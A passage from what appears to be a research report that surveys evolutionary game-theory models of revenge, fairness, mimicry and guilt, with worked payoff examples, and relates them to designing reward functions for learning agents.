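If entrants can see which incumbents are vengeful, they avoid those and enter only against tolerant ones. A vengeful incumbent then earns 3 and a tolerant one earns 2. If incumbents reproduce in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of vengeful to tolerant incumbents grows by half each generation. Starting from 1 in 100, vengeful incumbents become a majority after 12 generations and reach 99 per cent after 23. The taste for revenge spreads because it keeps entrants away, so vengeful incumbents never fight and never collect the bonus.

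Every bonus above 1 gives the same fitness, so a search could just as well return a bonus of 100 as one of 1.1. If agents with these two bonuses were later put in a situation where fighting meant losing 50 points, only the agent with the bonus of 100 would fight.

Selection would favour visible revenge if the search scored individuals against each other, but not if it scored whole populations on their average payoff. The two players' payoffs add up to 4 whether the entrant stays out or comes in and meets no resistance. If every agent spends half its time in each role, a wholly vengeful population and a wholly tolerant one therefore both average 2 points per game.

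If entrants can't tell whether an incumbent is vengeful, they have to rely on the share of vengeful incumbents in the population, *v*. Entering brings 2(1 − *v*) on average and staying out brings 1, so they enter when *v* is below one half. Vengeful incumbents then fight and earn 1 while tolerant ones earn 2, so the ratio of vengeful to tolerant halves each generation. A population that starts with 40 per cent vengeful incumbents has 25 per cent after one generation and about 8 per cent after three.

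When more than half of incumbents are vengeful, nobody enters, every incumbent earns 3, and selection favours neither type. The vengeful share can still drift below one half by chance, and then it collapses. If entrants come in by mistake a fraction *m* of the time, a tolerant incumbent averages 3 − *m* and a vengeful one 3 − 2*m*, so the vengeful share also falls slowly even while the threat of revenge deters almost everyone.

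Between these two cases, suppose entrants can tell what an incumbent wants with probability *p*, and otherwise know only the share of vengeful incumbents in the population. While the vengeful are a minority, a vengeful incumbent earns 3 if the entrant recognises it and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*p* on average. A tolerant incumbent earns 2 either way, so a rare taste for revenge spreads only if *p* is above one half. Once the vengeful are a majority, revenge can persist at a much lower *p*, because entrants now stay out unless they recognise a tolerant incumbent. The vengeful then earn 3 and the tolerant 3 − *p* on average, so any *p* above zero is enough if nobody makes mistakes. If entrants make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, *p* has to exceed about 6 per cent.

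Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied this kind of reasoning to agents that retaliate after it is too late to prevent the harm. He too found that incentives to retaliate could increase reproductive success.

### When others can see what an agent wants

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) proved that something similar holds in almost every game, not just those like the entry game, where the payoffs make deterrence valuable. For almost any way an agent's preferences could depart from its material payoffs, some degree of that departure increases its payoff if other players can see it. No selection process that favours higher payoffs will then lead the population to pure payoff maximisation.

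A firm that wants to outdo its rival can earn more profit if the rival knows about this preference, and less if it doesn't. For example, suppose two firms sell the same good. If they produce *x* and *y* units, each unit sells for 12 − *x* − *y*, and production costs nothing. When both firms care only about profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm instead wants to maximise its own profit minus its rival's, it maximises (*x* − *y*)(12 − *x* − *y*), which is highest when *x* is 6, whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this cuts its output to 3, so the price is 3, and the spiteful firm earns 18 while its rival earns 9. A rival that doesn't know continues to produce 4 units, so the price falls to 2, and the spiteful firm earns 12, a quarter less than the 16 it earned when both firms cared only about profit.

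The general proof separates two effects of a bias. Let Π be a player's material payoff, *x* its own action, *y* the other player's action and τ the strength of the bias. The effect of a slight increase in the bias is

dΠ/dτ = (∂Π/∂*x*)(d*x*/dτ) + (∂Π/∂*y*)(d*y*/dτ)

An unbiased player has already chosen the best action for itself, so ∂Π/∂*x* is zero when τ is zero, and a very small bias directly reduces its payoff by almost nothing. The second term, which comes from the other player's reaction, is almost never exactly zero, so a slight bias in one direction or the other must raise the player's payoff.

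Whether selection favours concern for the other player or spite depends on the game. A formula that Heifetz and colleagues derived in 2007 implies that selection favours concern when more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, as in a joint project, and spite when more effort by one makes effort less worthwhile for the other, as with the two firms. A search over reward functions in visible conditions should therefore find social motives of some kind, but the theorem gives no reason to expect human ones. Spite of this sort, unlike revenge, doesn't require an offence. The calculation also assumes that players can vary their actions smoothly. They can't in the entry game, where a bonus of 0.5 changes nobody's behaviour and so has no effect on fitness.

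*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) identifies a second regularity. When preferences are visible, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give everyone more if they all adopted it. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who feel guilty about defecting on each other but not on anyone else. They recognise their own kind and earn 2 by cooperating with them, and they still earn 1 by defecting against everyone else. The newcomers never do worse than the defectors and sometimes do better, so they spread. If they felt guilty about defecting on anyone at all, the defectors could exploit them.

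### When preferences are hidden

Most of this advantage disappears when agents cannot see each other's preferences. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that stable behaviour must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which payoffs are fitness alone. Agents may want things other than fitness, but they must behave as if each were maximising its own fitness given what the others do. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this in a more general model. They also found that even a very small chance of seeing the other player's preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden.

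In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) concluded that when preferences are hidden, a self-interested population resists small invasions by agents with other preferences in essentially any standard environment. In many environments, self-interest also takes over from any starting point. Their result requires society to form many subgroups.

These theorems are compatible with the entry game. An incumbent that fights gives up a point of fitness, so fighting can't be part of a stable outcome. But "stay out, or I'll fight" is a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant stays out and the incumbent never has to decide whether to fight. A hidden taste for revenge can therefore persist as long as nobody triggers it. An experimenter who looked only at the agents' behaviour would see no revenge and might conclude that they had no such motive.

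### Who meets whom

The hidden-preference results also assume that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, dropped that assumption and got a different result. They measure assortment with an index σ, the chance that a member of a new and very rare type meets another of the same type. The index is zero under random matching and one half for siblings if each child takes its preferences from one parent at random.

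Assortment also arises in less obvious ways. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, business schools have classes of 100 students, and a teacher with new ideas about business ethics influences 40 students in one class. For an influenced student, the chance that each classmate is also influenced is 39/99. Graduates form half of their partnerships with classmates, so σ is about 0.2, even though nobody can see anyone else's ethics.

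They proved that selection then favours an agent with the utility function

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*)

where π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from doing *x* when the partner does *y*. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would earn if its partner did the same as it does, and Alger and Weibull call the weight on this part the degree of morality. The reason is that a rare newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ, and its own kind will do what it does. Agents that already take this into account leave newcomers no better way to behave.

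In the report's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2σ − 1 points more to this agent than defecting, whatever it expects its partner to do. It therefore cooperates if σ is above one half and defects if it is below. Alger and Weibull use a version with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In their version, defection remains stable until σ reaches one quarter, agents cooperate some of the time between one quarter and two thirds, and they always cooperate from two thirds upwards.

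An agent with this morality can act as if it had a taste for fairness without having one. In another of their examples, chance makes one of two people rich and the other poor, and the rich one can choose to give the poor one some wealth. Suppose they have 10 and 2, and fitness grows with the logarithm of wealth. An agent with a degree of morality of 1 gives away 4, so both end up with 6. With a degree of one half it gives 2, and at one fifth or below it gives nothing. Alger and Weibull say that a concern for fairness may well motivate the giver, but that the evolutionary reason for giving is insurance, since the giver could as easily have been poor.

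Assortment also predicts little about revenge. In Alger and Weibull's analysis of the ultimatum game, an equal split is always a possible outcome, but it is the only one when the degree of morality is 1. At lower values, many divisions are possible, including some that depend on responders refusing small offers.

If agents can recognise each other's group, their morality becomes selective. In the business-school example, their degree of morality would be about 0.39 towards classmates and zero towards everyone else. Designers might see something similar if they let agents evolve in separate pools and then mixed them.

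Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2025) let agents choose their partners, and the agents' preferences affect both whom they choose and how they then behave. They found that selection can stabilise preferences that combine a liking for one's own type with efficient behaviour, because agents with these preferences create the assortment they need by choosing partners of their own type. Some researchers have since tested matching rules on agents that learn.

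### Revenge against unfair offers

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, cite a survey of three ultimatum game experiments in which 43 per cent of proposers offered an equal split. Responders refused more than 52 per cent of the offers below a quarter of the sum, even though refusing lost them money. Experimenters can rule out reputation as the reason by keeping players anonymous, so Huck and Oechssler wanted an explanation that worked when players could not see each other's preferences. They also doubted that preferences would be visible, because every responder has an incentive to look vengeful.

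They simplified the game so that two players divide 2 units and the proposer can offer either 1 or a small amount ε. Selfish responders accept both offers. Vengeful responders get extra satisfaction from refusing the small offer and always refuse it. Everybody in a population of *N* plays everybody else twice, once in each role. Players know how many vengeful individuals there are but not who they are.

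Suppose ε is 0.1, and one vengeful player lives among nine selfish ones. Refusals are rare, so all ten offer 0.1. As a proposer, the vengeful player meets nine responders who accept, and keeps 1.9 each time, for a total of 17.1. As a responder, it refuses every offer and gets nothing. A selfish player meets only eight responders who accept, which earns it 15.2, and it also accepts nine offers worth 0.9 in all, for a total of 16.1. The vengeful player finishes one point ahead because it is the only player who never has to make an offer to a vengeful responder.

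This advantage shrinks as the population grows. Each selfish player loses 1.9 against the single vengeful responder, while the vengeful player gives up 0.1 against each of the others. The vengeful player does better if *N* is below 2/ε, which is 20 in this example. With 30 players, the vengeful one earns 55.1 and each selfish one earns 56.1.

In the population of ten, the vengeful increase until there are six of them. Low offers are then no longer profitable, so every proposer offers an equal split and selection favours neither type. Huck and Oechssler emphasise that nobody has become fair. The vengeful resent a small share but would happily take a large one, and proposers offer half because they fear refusal. While the vengeful are spreading, revenge makes the group worse off, but it succeeds because it harms others more than the avenger. Players in an all-selfish population average 1 unit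 per game, whereas a lone vengeful player averages 0.95 and its companions about 0.89.

Huck and Oechssler extend the result to large populations made up of small groups. If the largest possible group is smaller than 2/ε and mutations are very rare, proposers make fair offers almost all the time, whatever the starting point. If groups are larger, some may settle on fair offers and others on selfish behaviour. A designer who ranks agents within small pools and breeds from those at the top would create the conditions for this kind of revenge, but one who compares each agent against a fixed score would not.

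The result also depends on selection acting on preferences. When Huck and Oechssler let it act on fixed strategies in the same game, low offers prevailed. A population that makes fair offers and refuses low ones can gradually lose its willingness to refuse, since nobody makes low offers. Once enough players would accept anything, those who make low offers can spread. When selection acts on preferences instead, proposers switch to low offers as soon as refusal becomes too rare, so the vengeful regain their advantage and their numbers recover. A search over reward functions and a search over hard-coded behaviours can therefore produce opposite results, even with the same game and fitness measure.

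### Reputation and chance as routes to fairness

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models another way for the willingness to refuse offers to survive selection. Its agents have fixed strategies, and fairness evolves when proposers can find out which offers a responder has accepted before.

In Huck and Oechssler's numerical example, everyone offers 1, but with probability *w* a proposer learns that a responder accepts low offers and offers 0.1 instead. A responder who would accept anything therefore loses 0.9*w* per game compared with one who insists on an equal split. Without reputation that loss was zero, so the willingness to refuse could disappear by drift. Selfish behaviour also remains stable, so in a mixture of fair players who refuse low offers and selfish players who accept them, the fair ones do better only if their share is above (1 −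 0.9*w*)/2. That threshold is 50 per cent with no information, 27.5 per cent when proposers learn about half of the responders, and 5 per cent when they learn about all of them.

Rand, Tarnita, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, modelled the evolution of fairness without reputation. Agents in their finite population make mistakes when judging how well others are doing and what strategies they use, so selection is weak and chance strongly influences which strategies spread. Across a range of settings, average offers were between 30 and 50 per cent of the sum, and the smallest share responders would accept averaged between 25 and 40 per cent, both similar to human behaviour.

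Chance helps fairness because the proposer loses more than the responder when a low offer is rejected. If proposers offer 10 per cent, a responder who demands 30 rejects the offer and loses 10 per cent of the sum, while the proposer loses 90. Weak selection therefore does little to remove demanding responders but still pushes proposers to offer more. In the extreme case where mutation scattered responders' demands evenly between zero and the whole sum, a proposer who offered a fraction *p* would succeed with probability *p* and earn *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so the best offer would be half.

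I think it's fair to call this the least flattering explanation of fairness, except that it has real implications for software.

Selection is also weak when a search procedure ranks agents on a few noisy games, so agents that refuse low offers might survive simply because nothing removed the tendency. Such refusals wouldn't be evidence of resentment. Agents in both of these models have fixed offers and demands, and no preferences that could count as a motive.

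### The problem of mimics

Frank's theory of emotions as commitments requires that others can see a person's emotional disposition, and critics have long pointed out that the visible signs can be faked. In the entry game, a bluffer could show the signs of a vengeful temper but tolerate anyone who came in. As long as entrants trust the signs and stay out, bluffers and the truly vengeful both earn 3. If 5 per cent of entrants come in by mistake, bluffers average 2.95 and the vengeful 2.90, so bluffers slowly become more common. Once bluffers make up more than half of those who show the signs, entrants stop trusting the signs and come in. The vengeful then earn 1 while bluffers earn 2, so the vengeful die out.

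One reply is that the display may be hard to fake. A bluffer gains 1 point by looking vengeful, earning 3 instead of 2. The signal stays honest if a bluffer loses more than 1 point by faking it and a sincere agent loses less than 1 point by showing it. Anger is a better candidate for a hard-to-fake signal than guilt. O'Connor notes that anger has a stereotypical facial expression and posture, whereas guilt has neither, and models of guilt tend to rely on costly apologies instead.

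Frank argued that some cheats can remain in a population, because people can spend resources to look more closely. Suppose an entrant can spend 0.1 points to find out whether a display is genuine. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of those who show the signs are bluffers. When bluffers are rarer than that, entrants don't check and bluffers prosper, but once they pass 10 per cent, entrants start checking and bluffers lose their advantage. The population can therefore settle with a small number of bluffers who benefit from the reputation of the rest.

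Heifetz and colleagues studied imperfect visibility through a worked example, because a general analysis is technically difficult when a game has many equilibria. They considered preferences that others see only some of the time, that others see with errors, and that agents must give up some payoff to signal. In all three cases, selection failed to eliminate biased preferences for almost all values of the model's parameters. This supports Frank's claim that visibility needn't be perfect, though it doesn't cover a mimic that can copy the signal exactly without giving up any payoff.

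In *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, Friedman and Singh (2004) describe three obstacles to the evolution of revenge. One is mimicry, in which individuals appear vengeful but don't retaliate. Another is that revenge often harms the avenger more than it benefits them. The third is a threshold, because a little vengefulness harms the avenger without deterring anyone, so it's hard to see how a population could get from none to enough. They argue that social norms within small groups can overcome all three. Members know each other well enough to notice someone who fails to retaliate when the norm requires it, and they can punish that person by lowering their standing. A bluffer might fool strangers but would lose standing within the group.

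*Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models large groups whose members meet at random and can make mistakes, both in how they act and in judging who is vengeful. The model has two long-run outcomes. In one, only the non-vengeful remain and nobody gains from cooperation. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful agents coexist, and both benefit from the trust that the threat of revenge makes possible.

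## Evolutionary theory: models of guilt and apology

A threat of revenge sustains cooperation only as long as nobody makes a mistake. When two grim triggers play each other, an accidental defection sets off permanent retaliation just as a deliberate one does. If each makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, about a third of their 20-round games will include an accident, after which both earn 1 point a round instead of 2.

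Guilt could repair such breakdowns. Modellers represent it in a game as a rule that a player who defects, by accident or by choice, gives up some fitness and then cooperates. Selection might remove the rule because of this loss, so modellers look for conditions under which selection keeps it.

### Apology after an accident

Rosenstock and O'Connor let five strategies compete in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators always cooperate, defectors always defect, and grim triggers never forgive a defection. Guilt-prone players behave like grim triggers, except that they apologise after defecting by accident and go back to cooperating with anyone who apologises to them. Fakers defect in every round and apologise every time.

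Players who fake apologies can profit wherever others forgive. The model limits this by making apologies lower the apologiser's payoff, much as people give something up when they offer gifts or accept punishment. Partners also see through some fake apologies, so these succeed with probability *p*, while sincere ones always succeed.

The same cost deters fakers more than guilt-prone players because a fake apology brings a smaller benefit. If the chance of another round is always 0.95, a player can expect 19 more rounds after the current one. A guilt-prone player who apologises for an accident earns 2 points instead of 1 in each of those rounds, a gain of about 19 points. A faker's apology brings one more chance to defect on a cooperator, worth 3 points instead of 1, before the faker has to bear the cost of apologising again. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare two people who have each stolen a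 cupcake. The one who means to stop benefits more from making amends, because the friendship with the baker can last, while the other will lose the baker's goodwill by stealing again tomorrow.

The easier fake apologies are to detect, the fewer points an apology has to deduct from the player making it for fakers to earn less than guilt-prone players. A rough calculation illustrates this, ignoring accidents and assuming that once a partner sees through a faker, the faker stops apologising and earns 1 point a round. Guilt-prone players earn 40 points on average with each other. A faker among them earns less than 40 if an apology deducts more than 19*p* − 18 points, where *p* is the probability that a fake succeeds. If fakes always succeed, the deduction has to be above 1 point. If they succeed 95 per cent of the time, just over 0.05 is enough, and below about 94.7 per cent no deduction is necessary.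 Rosenstock and O'Connor's full model, which includes accidents, has the same pattern. In their model, longer games also make guilt stable with smaller deductions and more convincing fakes.

A stable strategy can still be unlikely to evolve. Defection is always stable in this model, so whether guilt-prone players take over depends on the starting mixture of strategies. With an error rate of 1 per cent, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations of populations containing cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers. The populations moved towards either all guilt-prone players or all defectors. When fakes succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt-prone players took over from the most starting mixtures if an apology cost 0.4 points. When fakes succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the best cost was 0.2 points. At the lower success rates they tried, any cost made guilt less likely to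 evolve, because guilt-prone players lost points and gained little protection in return.

Guilt does best when fakers have to give up more than sincere players to apologise. This could happen if partners are suspicious of apologies that seem hollow and demand more before accepting them. When fake apologies succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt won more often as fakers had to give up more, and more often still when sincere players gave up nothing.

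Adding grim triggers helped guilt when apologizing reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, because grim triggers hurt defectors and fakers most. When apologizing reduced the payoff more, grim triggers did so well themselves that guilt won less often.

Guilt may also be useful before any offence. Rosenstock and O'Connor mention the stag hunt, in which two people can catch a stag together but either can leave to catch a hare alone. If his partner stays, a hunter who stays because he would feel guilty about leaving gains more than one who leaves, so selection can easily favour guilt here.

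### Guilt regardless of the partner

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues gave each agent a guilt counter that rises by 1 when the agent does something it treats as wrong. Once the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can accept a lower payoff to reduce it. This loss represents a sincere apology or, if an apology isn't possible, self-punishment, and the agent's partner gains nothing from it. The guilt counter builds on a proposal for battlefield robots that would lose the use of lethal force when their guilt score reached a limit.

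Most of the analysis compares agents that feel guilty after a single defection with agents that never do. We can call the two important guilty strategies the reformer and the backslider. A reformer defects in the first round, loses payoff to guilt, and cooperates from then on. A backslider loses payoff to guilt after each defection but keeps defecting. Both compete with cooperators and defectors that feel no guilt.

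Pereira and colleagues also include a guilt-prone cooperator, but it never defects, so it never incurs the guilt penalty and always scores the same as an ordinary cooperator. Any benefit from guilt that deters defection in advance would therefore not appear in the model.

Their payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one point lower than Rosenstock and O'Connor's, and a game lasts ten rounds without accidents. In the first version of the model, a reformer feels guilty whatever its partner does. Suppose the guilt cost is 1.1 and a reformer meets a defector. Both defect in the first round and get 0, and the reformer pays 1.1. It then cooperates for nine rounds and loses 1 point in each, for a total of −10.1. The defector gets 2 points in each of those nine rounds, for a total of 18. Two reformers each pay 1.1 after the first round and then earn 1 point a round, for a total of 7.9. In the second version,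 discussed below, a reformer's guilt depends on its partner. The totals for ten rounds are:

| | Partner is a reformer | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reformer, guilty regardless of partner** | 7.9 | −10.1 |
| **Defector, when reformers are guilty regardless** | 18 | 0 |
| **Reformer, guilty only if partner merits it** | 7.9 | 0 |
| **Defector, when reformers' guilt depends on partner** | 0 | 0 |

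The top two rows show why unconditional guilt fails. A defector outscores a reformer against either partner, so defectors spread whatever the mix of the two. Lowering the guilt cost doesn't help, because even at zero a reformer would get 9 points against another reformer, where a defector would get 18, and would lose 9 against a defector. Reformers do worse because they keep cooperating with partners who go on defecting. In simulations of 100 agents that tended to copy more successful ones, defectors dominated at every guilt cost.

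### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

In the second version, an agent feels guilty about defecting only if its partner cooperated, or defected and showed guilt about it. Pereira and colleagues justify this with the example of war, where people see little reason to feel guilty about harming someone who is trying to harm them. In later work, they call this conditional form social guilt and the unconditional form non-social guilt.

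A socially guilty reformer that meets a defector loses nothing and keeps defecting, so both get 0. But it gets 7.9 with another reformer. Reformers therefore do better than defectors once there are enough of them to meet each other. They resemble the newcomers in Dekel and colleagues' model, who cooperated only with their own kind.

The guilt cost can't be too low, or backsliders take over. At a cost of 0.5, a backslider that meets a reformer pays the cost ten times and still finishes with 13 points, while the reformer ends up with −9.5. The cost can't be too high either, or two reformers gain less from cooperating than they pay for their guilt. To find the limits, Pereira and colleagues ask which of two strategies earns more in an even mixture of both. Reformers beat defectors and backsliders if the guilt cost γ satisfies

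*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

where *c* is what cooperating costs, *b* is what it gives the partner, and Ω is the number of rounds. Here *b* is 2, *c* is 1 and Ω is 10, so the guilt cost has to be between 1 and 9.

The range is much narrower when all the strategies compete at once. Reformers were the most common type only at guilt costs between roughly 1 and 1.5. At a guilt cost of 1.1, the simulated population consisted of reformers 67 per cent of the time and defectors 30 per cent. Since reformers cooperate with each other in nine rounds out of ten, they alone account for cooperation in about 60 per cent of rounds. When *b* was 4, the range extended to a guilt cost of about 5.

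Ordinary cooperators behave well without needing guilt. In an even mixture, they average 9 points per game and reformers average 10 − γ, where γ is the guilt cost, so cooperators do better whenever γ is above 1. Cooperators then replace reformers, and defectors exploit the cooperators.

Agents with higher thresholds can defect several times before they feel guilty. If an agent tolerates five defections, the upper limit on the guilt cost falls from 9 to 4, and two such agents don't start to cooperate until the seventh round. A little tolerance can make reformers more common, but further tolerance only delays cooperation.

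All of this also requires guilt to be an honest signal. A backslider shows guilt without reforming, but it does lose points for its guilt. If an agent could display guilt without losing points and then continue to defect, reformers would cooperate with it, and it would get 18 points from each of them, the same as a defector gets when guilt is unconditional. Pereira and colleagues' model contains no such agent. Rosenstock and O'Connor's results suggest that social guilt could survive some such fakers if partners caught enough of them.

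### The cost of paying attention, and who the neighbours are

Checking whether a partner feels guilty may take effort, so *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) gives socially guilty agents an extra social cost and has them compete with non-socially guilty ones. A social reformer incurs this cost only in the first round if its partner also reforms, but in every round if its partner is an unrepentant defector.

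The social cost of checking creates a cycle. Non-social reformers do better than social ones because they behave the same way among themselves without bearing that cost. Defectors then exploit the non-social reformers. If the costs are low enough, social reformers can displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

In a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, even a small social cost (the cost of checking) sharply reduces cooperation. The conference version, *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations*, gives figures for a guilt cost of 1.5. Social reformers made up the population 51 per cent of the time when the social cost was zero and 24 per cent when it was 0.1, so cooperation occurred in about half and a quarter of all rounds respectively. When the social cost was 0.5, defectors made up the population all the time. Non-social reformers never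 exceeded 1 per cent.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then restricted who could meet whom. They placed 900 agents on a square lattice, a grid on which each agent plays with and copies only its four neighbours. They also used scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. Both arrangements create assortment, because agents copy their neighbours and those with the same strategy end up clustered together. The benefit *b* was either 2 or 4, and cooperating cost 1.

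| Population | Social guilt | Non-social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Well mixed** | Survives if checking costs little; most common at a guilt cost near 1 | Does not survive |
| **Lattice** | At *b* = 2, dominates at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 if checking costs 0 or 0.1; at *b* = 4, dominates only at high guilt costs | Survives in some numbers at middling guilt costs when checking costs between 0.1 and 1 |
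| **Scale-free** | At *b* = 2, much as on the lattice; at *b* = 4, can thrive even at a guilt cost of 7 if checking is free | At *b* = 4, common across the whole range of costs |

A calculation for a lattice shows how neighbours protect non-social guilt. Where non-social reformers and defectors meet along a straight border, each agent at the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other. At *b* = 4, a border reformer earns 27 − γ from each fellow reformer and −9 − γ from the defector, for a total of 72 − 4γ. The defector earns 36 from the reformer and nothing from its own kind, so the reformer earns more as long as the guilt cost, γ, is below 9. At *b* = 2, the reformer earns 18 − 4γ and the defector 18, so the reformer earns less at any guilt cost. Real borders are more ragged, but the comparison helps explain why non-social guilt does best when cooperation is very productive.

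Some of the extra cooperation in networks occurs without guilt. On the lattice at *b* = 4, guilt-free cooperators dominate over a wide range of costs because clustering protects them too. The network and well-mixed models also differ in more than who interacts with whom. An agent's fitness is its average payoff per partner in the well-mixed model, but its total payoff from all partners in the networks. With four neighbours, the same payoff advantage per partner therefore counts about four times as much when agents decide whom to copy. Mutation also reintroduces lost strategies in the well-mixed model, whereas the description of the network simulations includes only imitation. Clustering probably does have an effect, since much other work has found that networks help cooperators, but these simulations don't isolate its size.

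The journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), also finds that guilt-prone strategies dominate over a wider range of costs in networks than in well-mixed populations, and that clustering protects non-social guilt in particular.

### Whether the strategies amount to guilt

Rosenstock and O'Connor connect their strategy to guilt on the grounds that guilt leads people to apologise, so selection that favours apologising should also favour guilt. The same inference can't be made for artificial agents, because nobody has established what would cause one to apologise.

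Pereira and colleagues say that they model guilt explicitly. In a companion paper, *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues), they contrast this with Rosenstock and O'Connor's work, which they say represents behaviours associated with guilt but not how the experience itself affects an agent's fitness. The two models differ less than this suggests, because both subtract a number from the fitness of an agent that has defected. Rosenstock and O'Connor call this number the cost of apology, and Pereira and colleagues call it the cost of guilt. Pereira and colleagues also treat emotions as strategies with no "subjective quale", or felt quality. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, an article on the 2025 paper, likewise describes the agents' guilt as a drive for self-punishment programmed by the researchers.

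An obvious objection is that the model is about guilt mostly because its penalty is called guilt. The same numbers could describe a club with a joining fee. Two strangers begin by defecting, each gives up 1.1 points where the other can see it to prove that they intend to stay, and they then cooperate. Rosenstock and O'Connor themselves compare their guilt-prone strategy to a secret handshake.

Harm also plays a smaller part in the models than it does in guilt. A reformer defects on every new partner, including those who have done nothing to it, and then gives up the same amount of payoff however much the partner lost. An agent with a guilt-like motive should give up more for a worse offence and look for ways to put things right that require giving up less, but a reformer can't do either. Social guilt does resemble human guilt in one way, in that it disappears when the other side is hostile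 and shows no remorse. Even so, the evidence supports only the claim that the agents act as if they felt guilty.

### Surviving is easier than arising

In all of these models, the researchers wrote the guilty strategies themselves. In Pereira and colleagues' simulations, a single mutation can turn an agent into a complete reformer, because the reformer is one of five predefined strategies. The network simulations start with equal shares of six strategies, four of which are guilt-prone. The results show when selection would keep guilt once it existed, but not that a search would produce it.

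How hard that would be depends on what the agents start with. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's game, if accidents and fakers are ignored, guilt-prone players do better than defectors once they make up only about 5 per cent of the population. A lone social reformer faces an even lower barrier when checking is free, because it scores 0 against defectors, just as they do against each other. But it must start with the combined ability to register its own defection, recognise guilt in its partner, give up points and then change its behaviour. An agent that gives up points without changing is a backslider, which loses points whenever it meets its own kind. One that changes without checking is a non-social reformer, which defectors exploit. A search that altered one piece at a time would therefore get little reward for the intermediate steps. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge a similar gap in their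 own account, which doesn't explain how apologising and forgiving came to be joined in one strategy.

A search might also find a simpler solution, such as grim trigger, which neither Pereira and colleagues nor Cimpeanu and colleagues include among their strategies. In their ten-round game without accidents, two grim triggers would earn 10 points each, more than two reformers at any guilt cost, and a grim trigger would lose only 1 point to a defector. Guilt is useful when agents make mistakes, so a designer who wanted a search to discover it would need to include accidents. Rosenstock and O'Connor's game is the better model for this.

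These models also don't distinguish reward from fitness. They subtract the guilt penalty directly from fitness, whereas a guilt penalty in a reward function affects fitness only through the agent's behavior. An agent that cooperates to avoid the penalty never incurs it, so it loses only what it could have gained by defecting, or nothing if its partners would have retaliated.

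## Experiments with reward terms written by hand

Experimenters can add a guilt penalty to a learning agent's reward function and let the agent learn by trial and error how to respond. They have also written reward terms for inequity aversion and a few simple moral rules.

### The formula for inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people exploit a strong position in competitive markets but not in one-to-one bargaining, and why they give up money to punish free riders. They proposed that some people care about equity as well as money. If player *i* receives *r*ᵢ and there are *N* players, the player's utility is

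*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − [α/(*N* − 1)] Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − [β/(*N* − 1)] Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players *j*. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, and α is the player's dislike of being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion). The second adds up how far others are behind, and β is the player's dislike of being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion). Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β below 1, since a player with a higher β who led everyone else would throw points away just to shrink the lead.

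Suppose Ann gets 10 points, Ben 6 and Cal 2, and all three have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. Ann is ahead by 4 and 8, or 6 on average, so her utility is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Ben is 4 behind Ann and 4 ahead of Cal, which lowers his utility by 1 and 0.5, to 4.5. Cal is behind by 6 on average, so his utility is 2 − 3 = −1. If Cal could cancel the division and leave everyone with nothing, he would do it, although he would lose 2 points. Ann wouldn't give Cal one of her points, because reducing her average lead by 1.5 would add only 0.375 to her utility, less than the point she gave up. She would need a β above two thirds to make the gift.

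### Apples, waste and fines

The formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a video game collect rewards at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another eats one at step 12, a step-by-step comparison registers two inequalities between agents that have eaten the same amount. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by keeping a fading total *e* of each agent's rewards:

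*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ*e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

γ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards, and the designer chooses λ. At each step the agent receives its own reward minus the two inequity terms, calculated from the fading totals. It can also see everyone's total.

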